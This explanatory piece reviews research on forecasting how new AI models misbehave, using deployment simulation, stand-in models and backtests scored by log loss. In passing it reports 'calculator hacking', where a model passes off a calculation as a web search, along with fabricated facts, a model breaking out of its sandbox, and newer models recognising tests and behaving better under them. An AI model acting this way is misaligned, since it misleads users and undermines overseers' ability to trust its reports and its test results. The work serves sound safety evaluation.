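In predicting GPT-5.4's rates, simulation did not beat GPT-5.2's old rates on average, but the two were close. The median error was a factor of 1.47 with simulation and 1.53 with the old rates. The worst error was a factor of 21 with simulation, for calculator hacking, and about five with the old rates.

Williams and colleagues also report a correlation of 0.91, on a logarithmic scale, between forecast and real rates across 60 forecasts. A high correlation is easy to get here because some behaviours are always far more common than others. For GPT-5.4 alone, the forecasts correlate with the real rates at 0.88, and GPT-5.2's old rates correlate almost as strongly, at 0.87.

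Simulation was more useful for behaviours that changed more. It forecast better than the old rate for 8 of the 11 behaviours that changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but for only 3 of the 9 that changed less. A developer doesn't know before release which behaviours will change, so it may be sensible to use simulation mainly as a warning of large changes and to rely on the old rate where simulation forecasts little change.

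Because of a typing error, the team registered GPT-5.2's rate of fabricating facts as 74 per 100,000 instead of 267.7. Simulation had the better average score before this was corrected and the worse one afterward, but neither difference was statistically significant (p = 0.20 and p = 0.66, respectively).

The team ran GPT-5.4 on its own real conversations to find out where the errors came from. A perfect simulation would reproduce the real rates, so any gap must come from differences between the simulation and the live product. These differences caused most of the largest errors, and without them the worst error would have been a factor of about 2.5. Changes in what people asked therefore mattered less than the quality of the simulation, at least within a series of fairly similar models.

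### New and rare failures

Calculator hacking, in which the model passes off a calculation as a web search, was the only significant new kind of misalignment the team knew of in these ChatGPT releases. It appeared with GPT-5.1, and the automated audit of that model's simulated responses would have found it before release. But the team ran this audit after the release, and the failure was fairly common, so the result is only modest evidence that the method would find other failures.

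An audit of GPT-5.4's real conversations found no new kind of misbehaviour. The team assumed that the audit would catch any kind that appeared at least ten times in about 700,000 conversations. If so, the audit rules out new kinds that occur more often than about once in 35,000 responses, but provides little evidence about rarer ones.

Forecasts of known failures also have a lower limit, which OpenAI puts at about 1 in 200,000 messages. A failure at that rate has a 37% chance of not appearing in 200,000 simulated responses. Testers looking for rarer failures need targeted tests or methods such as amplification.

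### Simulating a coding agent

Replaying a conversation is harder when the model can use tools. A coding agent may make hundreds of tool calls that read files, change them or contact other systems. Running an untested model on live systems could cause the harm the test is supposed to prevent, so OpenAI had another model imitate the tools' responses.

In the first version of the simulation, a detector shown one real and one simulated continuation mistook the simulated one for real 11.6% of the time. OpenAI then gave the simulating model the original conversation, the code as it was at the time, a database of past tool responses and read-only access to some services. The detector's error rate rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

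OpenAI used this set-up to test GPT-5.5 on about 120,000 coding sessions between its employees and GPT-5.4. Rerunning the sessions with GPT-5.4 gave roughly the same rates of misalignment as the real sessions, while GPT-5.5 had higher rates in most of the categories tested. OpenAI would have missed this warning if it had assumed that GPT-5.5 would behave like GPT-5.4. Neither the paper nor the summary compares this forecast with GPT-5.5's behaviour after release.

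### What this means for stand-ins

Deployment simulation tests the candidate model itself, so it can't inform decisions a developer has to make before training that model. Once a usable checkpoint exists, the developer can replay conversations with it and has little reason to use an altered copy of the old model.

The results also suggest that it is difficult to predict a new model's behavior with a stand-in. Even the candidate, which has exactly the right weights, predicted the new rates no better on average than the old model's record did. Tests of an altered copy of the old model would rely on the same imperfect simulation, and the copy's weights would also differ from the new model's.

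That comparison is slightly unfair to simulation, because the old rates came from the live product and contained no simulation error. A developer could remove some of this error by using simulation to predict only the change:

forecast = old model's real rate × (new model's simulated rate / old model's simulated rate).

If the simulation makes both models look half as harmful as they are, the error cancels. The paper gives the necessary figures for nine kinds of disallowed content in GPT-5.4. For these, the adjustment would have lowered the typical error from about 1.5 times to 1.4, compared with 1.6 for the old rates. Nine behaviours in one update are too few to show that the adjustment works in general, but a tester could use the same formula with an altered copy in place of the new model.

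### When one model's tests already count for another

Developers already apply some test results from one version of a model to another, mostly when the versions are very similar. Anthropic takes snapshots of a model during training, and in its system card for Mythos 5.1 it reports results from the final snapshots unless otherwise specified. Outside evaluators may test other versions, with or without the training that makes the model refuse harmful requests, and their findings still contribute to Anthropic's release decision.

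One such version is "helpful-only", with no safeguards. It resembles the altered copies that safety researchers make, because testing it can show what the model could do if its refusals failed. When Anthropic tested how well Mythos 5.1 could run a covert influence campaign, the helpful-only version scored in the range associated with one of the company's risk thresholds. Anthropic called the result inconclusive because the test seemed too easy and used simulated targets instead of people.

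A judgement about one model can also support a judgement about another. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 notes that Opus 5 showed no new concerning alignment properties and was not more capable overall than Claude Fable 5, which the company had assessed as posing very low alignment risk. By September, Anthropic had changed its assessment of catastrophic misalignment risk from "very low" to "low" because incidents in cybersecurity tests had made it less certain. A developer that revises its assessment of a reference model also has to revisit every judgement that relied on that assessment.

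Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 uses an earlier model, Mythos 5.1, in a more limited way, to help interpret new test results rather than replace them. Anthropic had concluded that Mythos 5.1 could not replace the rare experts needed to develop new biological or chemical weapons. When it repeated its tests on Opus 5.5, it found only modest differences and noted that several of the weaknesses behind that conclusion remained.

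Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues more generally that experience with earlier Anthropic models makes severe, pervasive and undetected misalignment unlikely in the models it covers. One limitation it lists is that capabilities and tendencies might change suddenly with scale. Such a change would also make a stand-in built from an earlier model fail.

Under the European code, a model cannot count as "similarly safe or safer" if it has higher benchmark scores than the model it is compared with. This rule is cautious about capability, but a more capable model can behave more safely. For example, Mythos 5.2 is more capable than Mythos 5 and broke out of its sandbox far less often. The code's other conditions depend partly on which differences between the models the developer knows about, and therefore on what it has tested. A stand-in could contribute evidence about those differences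 once its forecasts had proved accurate for models that were later released.

### A backtest for altered copies

A backtest applies a forecasting method to past cases whose outcomes are known. To backtest a way of making stand-ins, a tester would take an old model, alter it as if the next release did not exist, and forecast how that release behaves. The scoring method used by Williams and colleagues would work for this with few changes.

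The tester first chooses pairs of successive releases and fixes the recipe for making the copies. For noised copies, the recipe specifies σ and the number of copies. For fine-tuned copies, it specifies training data that was available before the newer release. Testers can tune the recipe on earlier pairs but should then apply it unchanged to later ones. Splitting the pairs at random instead would let information from newer models influence forecasts for older ones.

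The tester then runs the stand-in on a fixed set of prompts and registers a forecast for each behaviour before anyone runs the newer model on those prompts. Blinding is harder with past models than with new ones, because system cards and news reports have already described how the past models behave. It would help if one team made the forecasts and another collected the results.

If K of the newer model's N responses show a behaviour, a forecast rate p receives the loss

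L(p) = −[K ln p + (N − K) ln(1 − p)].

A lower loss is better. The scoring rule is proper, meaning that a forecaster gets the lowest expected loss by giving the true rate. The invented example below shows the loss for several forecasts when 50 of 1,000 responses fail.

| Forecast | Loss |
|---|---|
| 2% (the old model's rate) | 214.8 |
| 4% | 199.7 |
| 5% (correct) | 198.5 |
| 12% | 227.5 |

A stand-in that predicts 4% is clearly more accurate than the old model. One that predicts 12% is less accurate than the old model, even though it correctly predicts an increase. This matters for altered copies because many of them exaggerate failures.

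A forecast of exactly zero would receive an infinite loss if the newer model failed even once. To prevent this, Williams and colleagues convert k failures in n responses into a forecast of

(k + ½) / (n + 1).

With no failures in 20 responses, the forecast is 2.4%. The same rule can be used to score a failure profile by adding up the losses on each prompt.

Testers should sample as many responses from the unaltered old model as from the stand-in. Otherwise ten noised copies with 20 responses each could do better than one original with 20 responses just because the sample is larger. Rare behaviours also require very large samples. If a rate rises from 10 to 15 per 100,000, a tester needs about 400,000 responses from each model before the expected difference is twice its standard error.

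This loss also gives most weight to common behaviours. In the GPT-5.4 study, fabricated facts affected the comparison with the old rates more than four times as much as all 11 kinds of disallowed content combined. Extremist content became more than five times as common but hardly affected the score. A safety backtest should therefore report serious failures separately or give them extra weight, fixed in advance.

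Failures that nobody has listed need to be scored differently. An auditor could read the stand-in's responses, write down every unfamiliar failure and then check which ones appear in the newer model. The score should also count false alarms, and a second auditor should do the same with the unaltered model's responses. If both auditors find the same failures, altering the model didn't improve the forecast.

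The main obstacle to a backtest may be the small number of past updates. Williams and colleagues treated each behaviour as a separate case and compared the average difference in loss with the averages they got by reversing the signs of the individual differences in every possible combination. In a backtest, one change in post-training can affect many behaviours at once, so it is safer to treat each pair of releases as a single case. With n pairs there are 2ⁿ combinations, so the smallest possible p-value is 1/2ⁿ, which is 0.0625 for four pairs and 0.031 for five. The four GPT-5 releases provide only three pairs.

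Outsiders could run these checks on successive open models, such as the Qwen, Llama, Mistral and Gemma releases that Sheng and Lu compared, using prompts from WildChat, a public collection of conversations with older ChatGPT models. When Williams and colleagues replayed 100,000 WildChat conversations with GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, their forecasts were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for recent private conversations. Simulations built from real conversations are also harder to recognise as tests. When the team asked GPT-5.2 to classify transcripts, it labelled about 5% of both real and simulated conversations as tests, but nearly all of the transcripts from conventional tests.

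Rerunning tests on new models can be cheap once the software works. Second Look Research, a group that replicates AI safety experiments, plans to repeat selected ones on new releases, mainly from papers it has already replicated. It expects a rerun to usually cost between $0 and $5,000, depending on the paper. Papers it has not replicated can be harder to rerun because their code may be incomplete or unpublished. A reader of the group's proposal warned that some experiments become very hard to rerun after their papers enter the training data, because newer models recognise the scenario as a likely test. In a backtest, the newer model might then behave well on prompts that were not in its predecessor's training data, making a good forecast look wrong. Using private prompts, or prompts written after both models' training data ends, would reduce this problem.
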